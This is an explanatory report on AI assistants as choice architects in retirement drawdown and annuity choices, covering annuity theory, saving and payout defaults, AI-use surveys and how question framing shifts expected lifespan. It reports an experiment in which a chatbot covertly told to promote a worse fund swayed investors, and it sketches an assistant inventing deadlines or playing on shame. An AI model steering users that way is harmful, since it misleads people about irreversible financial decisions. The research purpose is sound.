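# AI financial advisers as choice architects for retirement and annuity decisions

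## The retirement choices and the assistants people ask about them

AI assistants are conversational programs built on large language models (LLMs), which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and generate text in reply. Some, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take questions on any subject, while financial firms deploy others for their customers. People now ask them how much to save for retirement, how fast to spend a pension pot and whether to exchange some of it for an income that lasts until death. In answering, an assistant chooses which options to mention, in what order and in what words, and makes assumptions about whatever the person leaves out. Behavioural economists call this way of presenting options choice architecture. The advice also depends on what people report about themselves, such as how long they expect to live or how much risk they will accept, and their answers can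 change with the wording of the question.

### One client, three decisions

A client who retires today at 65 might have $300,000 in a pension pot. Two generations ago, an employer would more often have promised that person a monthly income for life. Employers have since moved towards defined contribution plans, in which the worker builds up an individual pot and carries the risk. Across seven countries with large pension systems, these plans held 37% of pension assets in 2003 and 58% in 2023, according to figures cited in *Risk Measures for DC Pension Plan Decumulation* (Forsyth and Li, 2024).

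By 65, the client has made the saving decision over about forty years of pay cheques. Savers have time to correct mistakes, since someone who finds at 50 that their pot is too small can pay in more or plan to work longer. Many people do save too little. According to CBS News' *More people are using AI for retirement planning*, American workers with a retirement plan have a median balance of $40,000, but say they need $1.5 million to retire comfortably.

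Drawdown means keeping the pot invested and withdrawing from it over retirement. The client has to pick a rate of withdrawal without knowing what markets will return or how many years the money must cover. Longevity risk is the risk of outliving one's money. If returns were certain, at 3% a year above inflation, the $300,000 would pay about $17,200 a year to age 90, or about $14,000 a year to age 100. A client who plans for 90 can therefore spend nearly a quarter more each year but has nothing left at 91. Forsyth and Li put a 65-year-old Canadian man's chance of reaching 95 at about 13%, which is too high to ignore but low enough that people would be reluctant to cut their spending for it. Uncertain returns make the choice harder, because losses early in retirement do more damage than the same losses later. The economist William Sharpe called drawdown "the nastiest, hardest problem in finance".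 Many retirees respond by spending less than their assets would allow, while others use a rule of thumb such as withdrawing 4% of the starting pot each year.

The client can also annuitize, which means using some or all of the pot to buy an annuity, an insurance contract that pays an income until death.

### What an annuity buyer gets and gives up

An annuity can pay more than cautious drawdown because buyers who die early help to pay for those who live long. Milevsky (2018), in *Swimming with Wealthy Sharks*, compares two 65-year-olds, one who will live exactly 10 more years and one who will live exactly 30. At 3% interest after inflation, an income of $25,000 a year costs $212,750 for the shorter life and $487,250 for the longer one, an average of $350,000. Milevsky's two retirees know their own prospects. Suppose instead that a client knows only that each lifespan is equally likely. A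 client drawing down savings alone must budget for 30 years, so $300,000 provides about $15,400 a year. In a large pool of such clients, the insurer needs to charge only the average price, so $300,000 buys about $21,400 a year for life.

That extra $6,000 comes from money that buyers who die early would otherwise have left to their heirs. A client who draws $15,400 a year and dies at 75 leaves more than $220,000 to heirs, while one who annuitized the whole pot leaves nothing. The basic contract has no cash value, so its owner cannot take out a lump sum for a new roof or a care home. Insurers also sell versions that guarantee payments for a set number of years or return part of the price at death, but these pay a lower income.

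Pools also mix people with different life expectancies. If both of Milevsky's retirees pay $350,000, the short-lived one transfers $137,250 to the other. Milevsky argues that the short-lived retiree may gain from the pool anyway, because that person's lifespan is more uncertain in proportion to its length. Someone who expects to live ten more years could live three times that long, but someone who expects thirty could not. Using US death rates by income, Milevsky finds that even the lowest earners benefit from pooling, provided they have no other guaranteed income for life. That condition matters a good deal because most American retirees do have such income.

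Annuitization is also hard to undo and hard to learn from. Buyers usually cannot cancel the contract after a short initial period. Savers can see the effect of their contribution rate in every annual statement and adjust it, but annuity buyers typically buy only once, and whether the purchase paid off depends on an age at death that may be thirty years away. Waiting is risky too, because a client who realizes at 88 that an annuity would have been wiser, but has spent nearly all their savings, can no longer buy much of one.

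### Yaari's result and the annuity puzzle

Economists' benchmark for the annuity decision comes from the life-cycle model, which describes how a person should save, invest and spend over a lifetime with uncertain income, returns and lifespan. Yaari (1965) added annuities to that model in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* and proved that a person with no wish to leave a bequest should convert all their wealth into annuities.

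The person in the model chooses a spending path, c(t), to maximize E[∫₀^ζ e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt], where ζ is the unknown number of years left to live, u is the satisfaction from spending and ρ is the person's impatience. *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality* (Milevsky, 2011) gives an equivalent form. The integral stops at death, so money left over counts for nothing. Yaari also assumed that insurers sell annuities at a fair price, with no margin for costs or profit, and that the person is unsure only about how long they will live.

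Under those assumptions, an ordinary bond pays the interest rate, r, while a fairly priced annuity pays r + λ, where λ is the death rate at the buyer's age. The extra return comes from the money left in the pool by buyers who die, which the survivors share. Because the annuity pays more in every situation the person cares about, they have no reason to hold the bond. On the mortality curve in Milevsky's slides, the extra return is about 0.8 percentage points a year at 65 and 6.7 points at 85. Theorists have since loosened several of Yaari's conditions. According to Milevsky's literature review, Davidoff, Brown and Diamond did so in 2005 and still found an important role for annuities.

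Retirees behave quite differently from what theory predicts. Few have all their wealth in annuities, and even fewer choose to buy one. Franco Modigliani drew attention to this in his Nobel Prize address in the 1980s, and economists call the gap the annuity puzzle.

Actual retirees don't fit the assumptions, which explains part of the puzzle. Public pensions are already annuities. If our client receives $2,400 a month from Social Security, the figure CBS News used for a hypothetical retiree, that is $28,800 a year for life before buying an annuity, so further protection against living long is worth less. Some people also want to leave money behind, but this can explain only so much. In the survey for Gallup's *Money and Meaning* (2026), 21% of US adults rated leaving an inheritance a high or very high priority, and the share was the same among the financially fulfilled and the financially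 stressed. Annuity prices are also not fair in Yaari's sense, because insurers add a margin and allow for the risk that their customers live longer than expected. Small purchases can be hard to make, and Forsyth and Li describe annuities with true inflation protection as virtually unobtainable in North America.

Health costs are a subtler reason for weak annuity demand. In Reichling and Smetters's 2015 model, which Milevsky summarises, a person's death rate can change unexpectedly. A bad diagnosis then lowers the annuity's value, because fewer payments are expected, just when medical bills arrive. This probably explains less in some countries than in others. Forsyth and Li note that Canadian couples aged 85 and over save or give away about a quarter of their income, although Canada has comprehensive public health care. Behavioural economists add that demand depends on how a seller describes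 the product.

It could be sensible for the client to annuitize only half of their savings, or none, even though the textbook answer is to annuitize all of them. The choice depends on the client's health, heirs, other income and likely medical costs, which an adviser has to find out.

### From a fixed questionnaire to a conversation

Automated financial advice is older than chatbots. A robo-adviser is a program that gives every client a fixed questionnaire and maps the answers to a portfolio. Two clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio, and the firm can inspect every question and every possible result in advance. With a general-purpose AI assistant, the client types whatever seems relevant, and the LLM composes a reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so the same message can bring different advice on different occasions. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de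 Silva and colleagues, 2026) also notes that, unlike robo-advisers, general-purpose LLMs are not optimised to improve households' financial decisions.

They also asked 1,000 US adults to write to an LLM about their finances. People's descriptions of their situations averaged 43 words, and their requests for spending advice and for investing advice each averaged 27. Only 34% of the descriptions contained a dollar amount.

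One 25-year-old listed their income, rent and savings, said they wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings, and asked where to put money now that interest rates were falling. The researchers replaced the personal details with those of a simulated saver (aged 26, earning $68,810, with $24,380 saved) and sent the message to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model recommended an emergency fund of three to six months' essential spending, automatic investment of perhaps 15–25% of gross pay, a monthly sum for fun, and low-cost index funds for the long term. A second model, following the researchers' rules, converted this advice into $44,378 to spend over the year, $5,400 for bonds and $12,445 for a diversified stock fund. About 70% of the new savings went into stocks, although the 25-year-old had never said how large a loss they could bear. An ordinary user would have to convert the advice into dollar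 amounts alone, with even more room for interpretation.

Leaving the planning horizon unstated can be costly for someone near retirement. CBS News asked Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity whether a hypothetical 50-year-old woman earning $70,000, with $185,000 saved, could retire comfortably at 65. Claude's and ChatGPT's answer was yes, narrowly, and Perplexity's was probably not. When the journalists asked about assumptions, they learned that the chatbots had assumed she would die at 90 and had left out the possible cost of long-term care. Claude then changed its assessment from "a tight but doable retirement" to "meaningfully underfunded". This was one informal test of one case, but the horizon matters for our client too, since planning to 100 instead of 90 cuts the budget by about $3,200 a year. Advisers report similar episodes. In *AI told this client when to retire. Mission Wealth's advisors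 disagreed* (Cohen, 2026), the president of an advisory firm describes clients who entered their own assumptions and got a reassuring forecast, which the firm's planning software then contradicted. The firm sells human advice, so it has a reason to tell this story.

Assistants can now get some of the missing facts from clients' financial accounts. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI opened a preview in May 2026 that lets US subscribers to its Pro plan give ChatGPT read-only access to their bank and investment accounts. These records contain balances and spending, but clients still have to state how long they expect to live and how they would react to a 30% fall in the market.

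### How many people ask

OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money, from budgeting to investments. Survey estimates of the share of adults who use AI for money matters range from 7% to more than half. The lower figures, all American, come from Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Gallup), El Issa and Renter's *Data* (NerdWallet), Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026), and Walster and Waters's *The Early Adopters* (Financial Health Network). The higher ones come from JD Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices*, the sample that Choukhmane and colleagues recruited, and, for the UK, a Lloyds Banking Group index that TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* (2025) describes.

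| Source | Date | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walster and Waters | 2025 | US consumers | A chatbot for financial advice | 7% |
| Kemp | Spring 2026 | US adults who sought financial guidance in the past year | AI tools as a source of that guidance | 18% |
| Verasight | March 2026 | US adults | Any use of AI for finances or investing | 25% |
| El Issa and Renter | June 2026 | US adults | Ever asking a chatbot a personal finance question | 26% |
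| Choukhmane and colleagues | Published 2026 | US adults on a paid survey site | An AI tool for financial advice or information, past three months | 48% |
| JD Power | July 2025 | US consumers | An AI tool for financial advice or information, past three months | 51% |
| TechRepublic | 2025 | UK adults | AI tools for budgeting, saving or information about money, past year | 56% |

Gallup's 18% is a share of the three-quarters of US adults who sought guidance from anyone, so it represents about 13 or 14% of all adults. Cohen incorrectly gives it as a share of all adults. Gallup also listed AI separately from "own internet research", which 73% of guidance-seekers chose, and some people who had asked a chatbot a question may have ticked only that.

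JD Power asked a much broader question, about "advice or information" from any AI tool. Looking up a savings rate would count, and reading the AI summary above search results might too. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 60% of US adults read such summaries.

Even a loose definition does not fully explain the gap. Pew's survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 found that 49% ever use a chatbot for any purpose, so it is hard to see how half the country could have consulted chatbots about money in a single quarter of 2025. Only 27% of JD Power's respondents said they never use AI for banking and financial services, which suggests that the sample leaned towards keen users or that respondents understood "AI" very broadly. Choukhmane and colleagues recruited through Prolific, whose members answer online surveys for pay and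 are likely to be at ease with new software. The lower figures are the better guide for the United States: roughly a quarter of adults have at some time asked an AI assistant about money, and perhaps one in seven sought guidance from one over a year.

Fewer people act on AI's answers than ask for them. In Verasight's survey, 9% of adults had relied on AI's answers when deciding how to save, budget or spend, and 5% had done so when making a specific investment.

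People of our client's age are the least likely to ask AI for guidance. Gallup found that 7% of baby boomers do, against about a quarter of the two youngest generations, and Pew found that about three-quarters of Americans over 65 never use a chatbot. The figure again depends on the question's wording. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* puts it at 30% of boomers in a TD Bank survey about using AI to make financial decisions. In Britain, MoneyAge's *28 million adults using AI tools for managing money* reports from the Lloyds index that 39% had turned to AI for future planning, such as information on pensions. Relying on AI when withdrawing a pension is much rarer. Tapper's *Scottish Widows* (2026) quotes a survey by the pension provider of that name, in which 5% of people aged 50 and over planned to rely on AI tools before taking money from their pot, and 10%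 of retirees would be comfortable with AI suggesting how to withdraw it.

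## What makes an assistant a choice architect

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "choice architecture" in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They use "choice architect" for anyone who organises the setting in which other people make decisions. One of their examples is the person who lays out a school cafeteria. The food has to go somewhere, and children take more of what they can easily see and reach, so the layout affects what they eat whether or not anyone planned it. A pension provider that designs a form is a choice architect in the same way, and so is an AI assistant that answers a question about retirement. Some of the assistant's choice architecture comes from the company that trained the model and wrote its instructions, and some arises by accident in a particular reply.

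### One conversation, altered step by step

Suppose our client asks an assistant what to do with the $300,000 pot. The assistant describes drawdown, a full annuity and a half-and-half split at about equal length, then asks which appeals. Even this plain reply has a choice architecture, because it puts drawdown first and includes only three options.

If an assistant lists an annuity first and expresses it as a monthly income, its reply contains a nudge, Thaler and Sunstein's term for a feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without removing any option or much altering the financial incentives. The client can freely ignore it.

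An assistant might work for the client's pension provider, which will put half the pot into an annuity on the client's birthday unless the client objects. This is a default, the kind of nudge that researchers have studied most in retirement saving. The assistant can also set a default within a calculation, such as budgeting to age 90 when the client has not mentioned lifespan, and the client may never notice it.

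If the reply ends with advice to annuitize half, without the automatic purchase, it is a recommendation. The assistant openly tells the client what to do, and nothing happens until the client does it. If the client hesitates and the assistant gives reasons, such as the chance of living to 95, it is now trying to persuade, that is, to change the client's mind with arguments the client can examine. An assistant can use persuasion to support a bad recommendation as well as a good one.

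Finally, the assistant could change the reasons it gives. It might falsely tell the client that the quoted rate expires tonight, or dwell on the shame of becoming a burden to one's children without mentioning that the purchase is irreversible. Most people would call this manipulation. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, but a common one is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of engaging it. One rough test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew how it worked. A client will probably not mind learning that the annuity came first because the list was alphabetical, but will mind learning that someone invented the deadline.

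These categories overlap in practice. For example, one of the first studies of automatic saving found that people often read a default as a recommendation.

### Saving defaults and how they fade

Until April 1998, employees of a large American health care and insurance company had to sign up to pay into its 401(k), a tax-favoured, employer-run retirement account. From then on the company enrolled new hires automatically, putting 3% of their pay into a money market fund (a cautious, cash-like investment) unless they opted out. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared people hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after, when each group had been there for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one. Automatic enrolment also narrowed the participation gap between Black and white employees from over 20 percentage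 points to 7.

Automatic enrollment also lowered the average contribution among participants from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. About three-quarters of those enrolled automatically were still contributing exactly the default 3%, a rate that only about a tenth of other participants chose. Multiplying these averages by the participation rates shows that the average contribution across all new hires, including those who contributed nothing, rose from about 2.7% to 3.8%, a much smaller gain than the jump in participation suggests. Madrian and Shea estimate that roughly 12% of the new hires were at 3% but would otherwise have picked another rate. They attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice from the company.

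Later work lowered the estimated gain further. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before, and followed them for up to five years. They estimated an average effect of 0.6% of income. Extrapolating from the first year in the job, as the early studies did, would have given 2.6%. Automatic enrolment on its own added 0.6% of income, and automatic increases on top of it added 0.2%.

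Part of the explanation is that employees who were not automatically enrolled gradually signed up and raised their own contributions. Many others declined the automatic increases, and in a wider set of 21 plans only 43% of employees accepted the first one. People also changed jobs, sometimes before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and when they left, they cashed out 42% of their balances. The sample of nine firms is small. When the researchers assumed the higher acceptance rates that the fund manager Vanguard reports, the effects of policies with automatic increases rose to around 1% of income, still far below the early estimates.

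The effect of a saving default fades because people can choose again every month, whether or not they were enrolled automatically. Our client can't choose again with an annuity, so a default at that point could change behaviour less than automatic enrolment did and still do more lasting good or harm.

### Defaults at the moment of annuitizing

Workplace pensions in Switzerland are compulsory, and retirees can often choose between an annuity and cash. *The Choice between an Annuity and a Lump-Sum* (Bütler and Teppa, 2007) uses payout records for 4,544 people who had retired from ten companies, with about $400,000 at stake on average. Nine of the companies paid an annuity unless the retiree asked for something else. The tenth paid a partial lump sum worth a year's salary by default. Across the sample, about 72% of retirees took the full annuity. Belonging to the tenth company raised the share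 of the pot that people withdrew in cash by more than 30 percent.

Data from one company cannot separate the effect of the default from everything else about its workforce. Swiss annuities were also generous in those years, partly because the law required it, so many people would have chosen them anyway. At one of the nine companies, 74% of retirees turned down the annuity even though it was the default. The fund's representative attributed this to custom among colleagues.

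Better evidence comes from Sweden, where a large pension plan for white-collar workers pays an annuity from 65 unless the member picks a fixed term of 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. *Health Shocks and Annuity Choices* (Hagen, Hodor and Hurwitz, 2026) studies members with cancer, for whom the annuity was probably a poor deal. It estimates that the average person with cancer could expect $44,455 from the annuity and $66,012 from the five-year option. The paper compares about 15,000 people first diagnosed with cancer in the three years before retiring with about 15,000 first diagnosed in the three years after, when the choice was already final. In the earlier group 72% still took the annuity, against 75% in the later one. The gap was about 4 points after adjusting for other differences, and 8.7 points for digestive cancers, which have poor survival rates.

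The plan's default never changed during the period, so the records could not show whether it was responsible. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which students at two Israeli universities split a sum between an annuity and cash. A computer then drew each student's lifespan, from a range of 0 to 400 months for some and 0 to 200 for the rest. The annuity's price assumed the longer range, so it was a worse deal for students with the shorter one. Without a default, those students put 17 points less into the annuity than the others. When the screen opened with a full annuity already filled in, the difference was 2.2 points, so the default had its strongest effect on the students with the most reason to reject it.

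Other laboratory results are less consistent, as Hagen and colleagues acknowledge. An Australian experiment from 2017 found that defaults substantially affected annuity choices, while an American one from 2008 and another from 2024 found no effect. The Swiss and Swedish records are better evidence of whether people stay with an annuity default, because those retirees were deciding about their own pensions. The student experiment is more direct evidence of why people stay, although the students were young and the sums small.

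Legislators are adopting defaults of this kind anyway. Britain's Pension Schemes Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to *The Pension Schemes Act 2026* by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Workplace defined contribution schemes will have to design a default way of paying out pensions. CMS's *The Pension Schemes Act 2026 for FCA-regulated pension providers and other firms* explains that this default will apply unless the member chooses another option. The default must provide a regular income, according to Linklaters' *Pension Schemes Act 2026*. That need not mean an annuity, and much of the detail has yet to be set in regulations.

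American policy is more permissive. The Labor Department has concluded that investments with a lifetime income feature can serve as a plan's default, which receives the money of workers who make no choice, according to Haynes Boone's *DOL Lifetime Income Investment Options Guidance for Qualified Default Investment Alternatives*. The LIFE Act, reintroduced by two members of Congress, would let default investments include a limited annuity component that savers cannot readily cash in, according to PLANADVISER's *Retirement Industry Rallies Around LIFE Act*. The Center for Retirement Research's *Annuities Are Coming to More 401(k) Plans* objects that these products probably cost more and return less than ordinary default funds, and may carry a fee for changing provider when someone switches jobs. It argues that only workers who would gain should end up in them, and that a default does not identify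 those workers well. The Swedish findings support that objection.

### From the form to the chat

A default takes effect if the person does nothing, whereas advice has no effect until the person acts on it, and Verasight's survey suggests that few people do. People who stay with a default may barely notice that they made a choice. In *Partial recall*, a study of Swedish pensioners, only 40% of those who had received the default annuity correctly remembered their payout decision, compared with 77% of those who had opted for a fixed term. Someone who asks a chatbot about annuities has at least begun to think about them. The jump from 37% to 86% therefore doesn't show how many people would follow a chatbot's recommendation.

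Two features of enrolment defaults do carry over to assistants. Employees took a 3% default as advice although nobody had advised them, so users may well read a figure in a sample calculation the same way. An unstated assumption in a calculation also works through inaction, because it stands unless the user challenges it. If a provider let an assistant move money, the assistant would be able to set defaults that take effect unless the user acts, as automatic enrolment does. OpenAI's connection to bank accounts is read-only, so it does not allow this.

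In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) study what happens when people must choose straight after getting advice. The University of Bayreuth researchers ran an online experiment with 3,700 people in April and May 2026. Participants playing investors decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%.

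The final payout is (x − b)(1 − a)G, where x is the amount invested each period, b the purchase fee, a the final fee and G the growth of the market over the six periods. Since G is the same for both providers, the better one depends only on x, however the market does and however much risk a person would accept. Before market growth, a person investing 50 units keeps 48 × 0.91, or 43.7, with the low-commission provider and 44 × 0.97, or 42.7, with the other. At 100 units the other provider is better, with 91.2 against 89.2, and the two are equal at about 67 units. Few people would see at a glance which provider is better for them.

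Some participants chose alone, while others first had to exchange at least one message with either a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or another participant acting as an adviser. The researchers randomly picked which provider the chatbot would promote and did not tell investors about this instruction. In one version, the chatbot belonged to the investor's bank, and investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on their choice.

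| Source of advice | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant, paid by result | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better provider. The same chatbot could raise that share by more than 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30, and knowing about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. In a smaller follow-up group, self-described professional advisers came closer to the chatbot's influence but did not match it. Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Merkle, in which participants were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional.

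These effects are large, but the design removed most of what normally keeps people from acting on advice. Participants could not delay the decision or ask a spouse, and they earned £4.46 on average, of which £2.50 was guaranteed. Our client could delay or ask a spouse, and has $300,000 at stake. On the other hand, participants could have used a calculator to catch the chatbot recommending the worse fund. Our client cannot calculate whether an annuity was the wrong choice, so a one-sided case for it would be harder to spot. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

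### What an assistant controls

An assistant influences the client first through its questions, because each one draws attention to a particular consideration. The messages that Choukhmane and colleagues collected rarely contained enough information for a plan, so an assistant has to ask for the rest, guess it, or leave it out. "Do you want to leave money to anyone?" makes the client think about the inheritance an annuity can reduce, while "What would you live on at 95?" brings up the lifetime income it can provide. Questions can also help prevent the kind of harm the Swedish default caused. Hagen and colleagues describe how members of that plan got a standard letter about their expected pension, and how the rate for converting it into a fixed-term payout took no account of health. Asking about serious illness before suggesting anything would at least make health part of the decision.

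The assistant has to assume whatever it does not ask about. In the CBS News test, the chatbots assumed death at 90. Assumptions about preferences are harder to see, but *AI and Perception Biases in Investments* (Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to expose them. In a survey, 1,272 Americans rated stocks, bonds and cash as investments from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions 150 times, telling it to imagine being a survey participant but not what sort of person to be. On average, people gave stocks 3.8, bonds 3.6 and cash 3.1, while the model gave them 4.6, 4.0 and 2.9.

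The researchers sorted the human answers into eight groups by sex, age and income, and checked which group each run of the model most resembled. In 83% of runs, the model most resembled people under 39 with high incomes, who make up less than 30% of the population. Removing the word "online" from the instructions, in case it had suggested a young respondent, barely changed the result.

The researchers tested whether the model favours stocks because it answers as a certain kind of person. They added invented examples to the prompt in which young, well-paid people disliked stocks and older, poorer people favoured them. As the number of examples grew, the model's ratings turned against stocks. This suggests that it had been answering as a young high earner from the start, and continued to do so when the examples changed what such people prefer.

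Telling the model the person's sex, age band and income band removed most of the problem. Over 1,200 such runs, the average ratings for the eight groups correlated with the human averages at 0.73. Some of that agreement arises because nearly everyone ranks stocks above cash, but the correlations were about as high for stocks alone (0.78) and cash alone (0.77). The correlation was weaker for bonds (0.58), which women rated lower than men did, while the model's ratings showed the opposite. These are also group averages, and our client may be nothing like the average 65-year-old.

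The study had GPT-4 play an investor rather than advise one, and that model is several generations old. A current assistant may draw more cautious conclusions from the word "retire". Still, the same problem could plausibly arise in advice. If the client does not mention their age or income, the model may assume ones that don't match theirs. The client can reduce that risk by stating both, although few people would know to.

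The assistant also decides which options to name, which can affect what people choose. KPA, which manages pensions for Swedish local government employees, had a life annuity as the default on its application form, though members could choose to take the money over five years instead. In 2008 it added a tick box for the five-year option, and the share choosing that option rose by about 30 percentage points, according to Jönköping University's *Small changes in pension information have big effect on payment choices* (2021). In 2011 KPA replaced that box with one for ten years. The share choosing ten years then rose by about 30 points, and the share choosing five years fell by as much. Neither the available options nor the default changed during the period, as *A Nudge to Quit* (Hagen, Hallberg and Sjögren, 2022) stresses. The five-year box also led some people to work less.

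A tick box makes an option easier to notice and to choose. Mentioning an option in a chat only makes it easier to notice, so the effect may be smaller. But KPA's members could find the unlisted options elsewhere in their paperwork, whereas a client who has never heard of an annuity that guarantees ten years of payments will not ask about one. Assistants can also bring up topics and products that the client never raised.

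The remaining choices are order and tone, and there is less evidence on their effects. The Swedish letter to white-collar workers gave the annuity's monthly amount prominently and dealt with fixed-term payments on the last of seven pages. That probably helped the annuity, but the annuity was also the default, so the effect of position can't be isolated. Greubel and colleagues compared chat transcripts to see why the chatbot had more influence than people did. The chatbot and the people used similar arguments, mostly about fees, and gave a clear recommendation about equally often. The chatbot wrote longer messages in a more uniformly analytical style, but this explained little of the gap in influence. A persuasiveness score explained a good deal more, but GPT-5 mini produced the scores and had also written the chatbot's messages, so it was not an independent judge.

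### Is a neutral design possible?

Thaler and Sunstein argue that no design is neutral, since a cafeteria has to put some food first. The same seems to be true of an AI assistant. If it shuffles the order of options at random, the effects even out across a million users, but each user still sees one option at the top. Listing all thirty products also steers people, even if only by making them more likely to give up. Showing a client a budget to age 90 beside one to age 100 is more informative than showing one budget, but someone still has to pick those ages. If the assistant declines to answer, the client falls back on the pension plan's default, which in Sweden is an annuity and in many American plans is to leave the money invested.

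Some influence is unavoidable, but designs differ in how much they influence people, and having to choose an order for the options does not justify choosing the most profitable one. In the Bayreuth experiment, when researchers gave GPT-5 mini the same facts with no instruction to promote anyone, it identified the better provider in 99% of 1,000 trials. All three versions of the chatbot had a choice architecture, but only one pushed people towards the worse fund.

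Designs also differ in how much they let a person's circumstances affect the outcome. In the student experiment, a shorter life expectancy cut annuity demand by 17 points on a blank screen and by 2.2 points on a prefilled one. Even the blank screen influenced the choice, since it offered only an annuity and cash. Designers could test an assistant the same way, by changing one relevant fact about an otherwise identical client, such as a cancer diagnosis, and checking whether the advice changes as it should.

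A screen with no preselected option suits people who are ready to choose, while automatic enrolment did most for employees who would otherwise have put the decision off for years. An assistant has an advantage over a form because it can ask about health, heirs and other income before it suggests a starting point. But that only helps if the client's answers are reliable, and a small change in the wording of a question can change how long people say they expect to live.

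## How the wording of a question changes expected lifespan

To plan our client's retirement, an assistant needs some idea of how long the money has to last, and the obvious way to get one is to ask the client how long they expect to live. Few people have an answer ready, as they do for their date of birth. Most put one together on the spot from whatever comes to mind, such as a mother who died at 91, a recent chest pain or a half-remembered national average. Psychologists call a belief formed in response to a question, instead of retrieved from memory, a constructed belief. Such a belief can still be sensible, but details of the question that have no bearing on anyone's health can affect which thoughts come up, and so change the answer.

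### Living to 85 and dying by 85

In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) asked some respondents to estimate their chance of living to a given age or beyond (the live-to frame) and others to estimate their chance of dying at that age or younger (the die-by frame). Across three studies with about 2,300 respondents, life expectancies were 7.4 to 9.2 years longer in the live-to frame. The two frames should give about the same result, since someone who sees a 60% chance of reaching 85 ought to see about a 40% chance of dying before then.

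*New Takes on the Annuity Puzzle* (Butler, 2022), written for an institute that the annuity industry backs, describes the studies. In the first, 1,444 US residents aged 18 to 83 used on-screen sliders to estimate their chances of living to, or dying by, a series of ages. People in the live-to frame gave themselves a 55% chance of being alive at 85. People in the die-by frame put their chance of being dead at 68%, which leaves only 32% for being alive. The 55% and 68% add up to 123%, whereas the overlap between the two questions, which both include people who die at 85, could account for only a few points above 100%. It made no difference whether the sliders began at 55, 65 or 75.

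The researchers limited the second study to 514 people aged 45 to 65 so the results would be easier to compare with the US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. The gap was almost the same. Participants estimated a 52% chance of being alive at 85 in one frame and 30% in the other. In the third study, the estimates were 57% and 33%.

### How percentages become a lifespan

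None of these respondents named an age at which they expected to die, so the researchers had to infer one. Comerford and Robinson (2017), in *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life*, used the same method and explain the steps. They took each person's stated chances of being alive at 65, 75, 85 and 95, after converting die-by answers into chances of survival. They added a 100% chance at the person's current age and a 0% chance at 130. Then they used a regression to fit a Weibull curve, a standard formula for how survival falls with time:

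S(t) = exp[−(t/a)^k]

Here S(t) is the chance of living at least t more years, the parameter a stretches or shortens the curve, and k controls how quickly the risk of death rises. The person's estimated lifespan is the age at which the curve falls to 50%, which comes a(ln 2)^(1/k) years from now. For example, if a 50-year-old gave a 64% chance of reaching 75 and a 40% chance of reaching 85, a curve through just those two answers would cross 50% shortly before age 81. The "life expectancy" in these studies is therefore an estimated median, taken from a curve that the person never saw.

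Some answers do not fit any survival curve because they imply that the respondent is more likely to be alive at an older age than at a younger one. Of Comerford and Robinson's 220 respondents who gave percentages, 28 made this error, and 24 of those 28 had answered in the die-by frame. In Payne's first study, 16% of respondents made the same kind of error. Both teams excluded these people, so the gaps of seven to nine years come from respondents who handled percentages reasonably well.

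### Why the frame matters

Payne and colleagues explain the gap with query theory. In this theory, people answer a hard question by asking themselves a series of smaller ones, and the wording affects which ones they ask and therefore what they remember. "Will I live to 85?" leads people to think of reasons they might survive, such as long-lived relatives or regular exercise, while "Will I die by 85?" leads them to think of reasons they might not, such as a father's heart attack. They then give too much weight to the reasons that come to mind more readily.

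In the third study, participants wrote down their thoughts about living to, or dying by, 85 before giving their estimates. Afterwards they marked each thought as being about life, death or neither, and as positive, negative or neutral. According to *Life Expectancy Predictions*, a summary by the Russell Sage Foundation, which funded the work, people in the live-to frame had more thoughts about living and fewer about dying. They also had more positive thoughts about being alive at 85, and people with more of these thoughts gave higher chances of reaching that age. This fits the theory well, but the researchers did not control what participants thought about, so the frame could have changed both the thoughts and the estimates in some other way. Butler also notes that the number of positive thoughts probably does not explain the whole gap between the two frames.

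Comerford and Robinson suggest a more mundane cause that could operate alongside it. Suppose someone believes they have a 15% chance of being alive at some age but always reports percentages 5 points too high. Asked for the chance that they will be alive, they say 20%. Asked for the chance that they will have died, they say 90% instead of 85%, which implies a 10% chance of being alive. They therefore seem more optimistic when asked about living than when asked about dying, though their belief is the same.

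People can round their answers differently depending on how a question is worded. In one study, 18 respondents under 65 said they were 100% certain to reach 65 when asked about their chance of living to that age, but only three gave a 0% chance when asked about dying by then. Percentages are also a poor guide to what people mean. In the 2006 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, 23% of those who answered put their chance of living to 75 at exactly 50%. When interviewers followed up, only 37% of that group said they thought living to 75 and dying before then were equally likely. Many of the rest may have meant that they had no idea.

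### When people name an age

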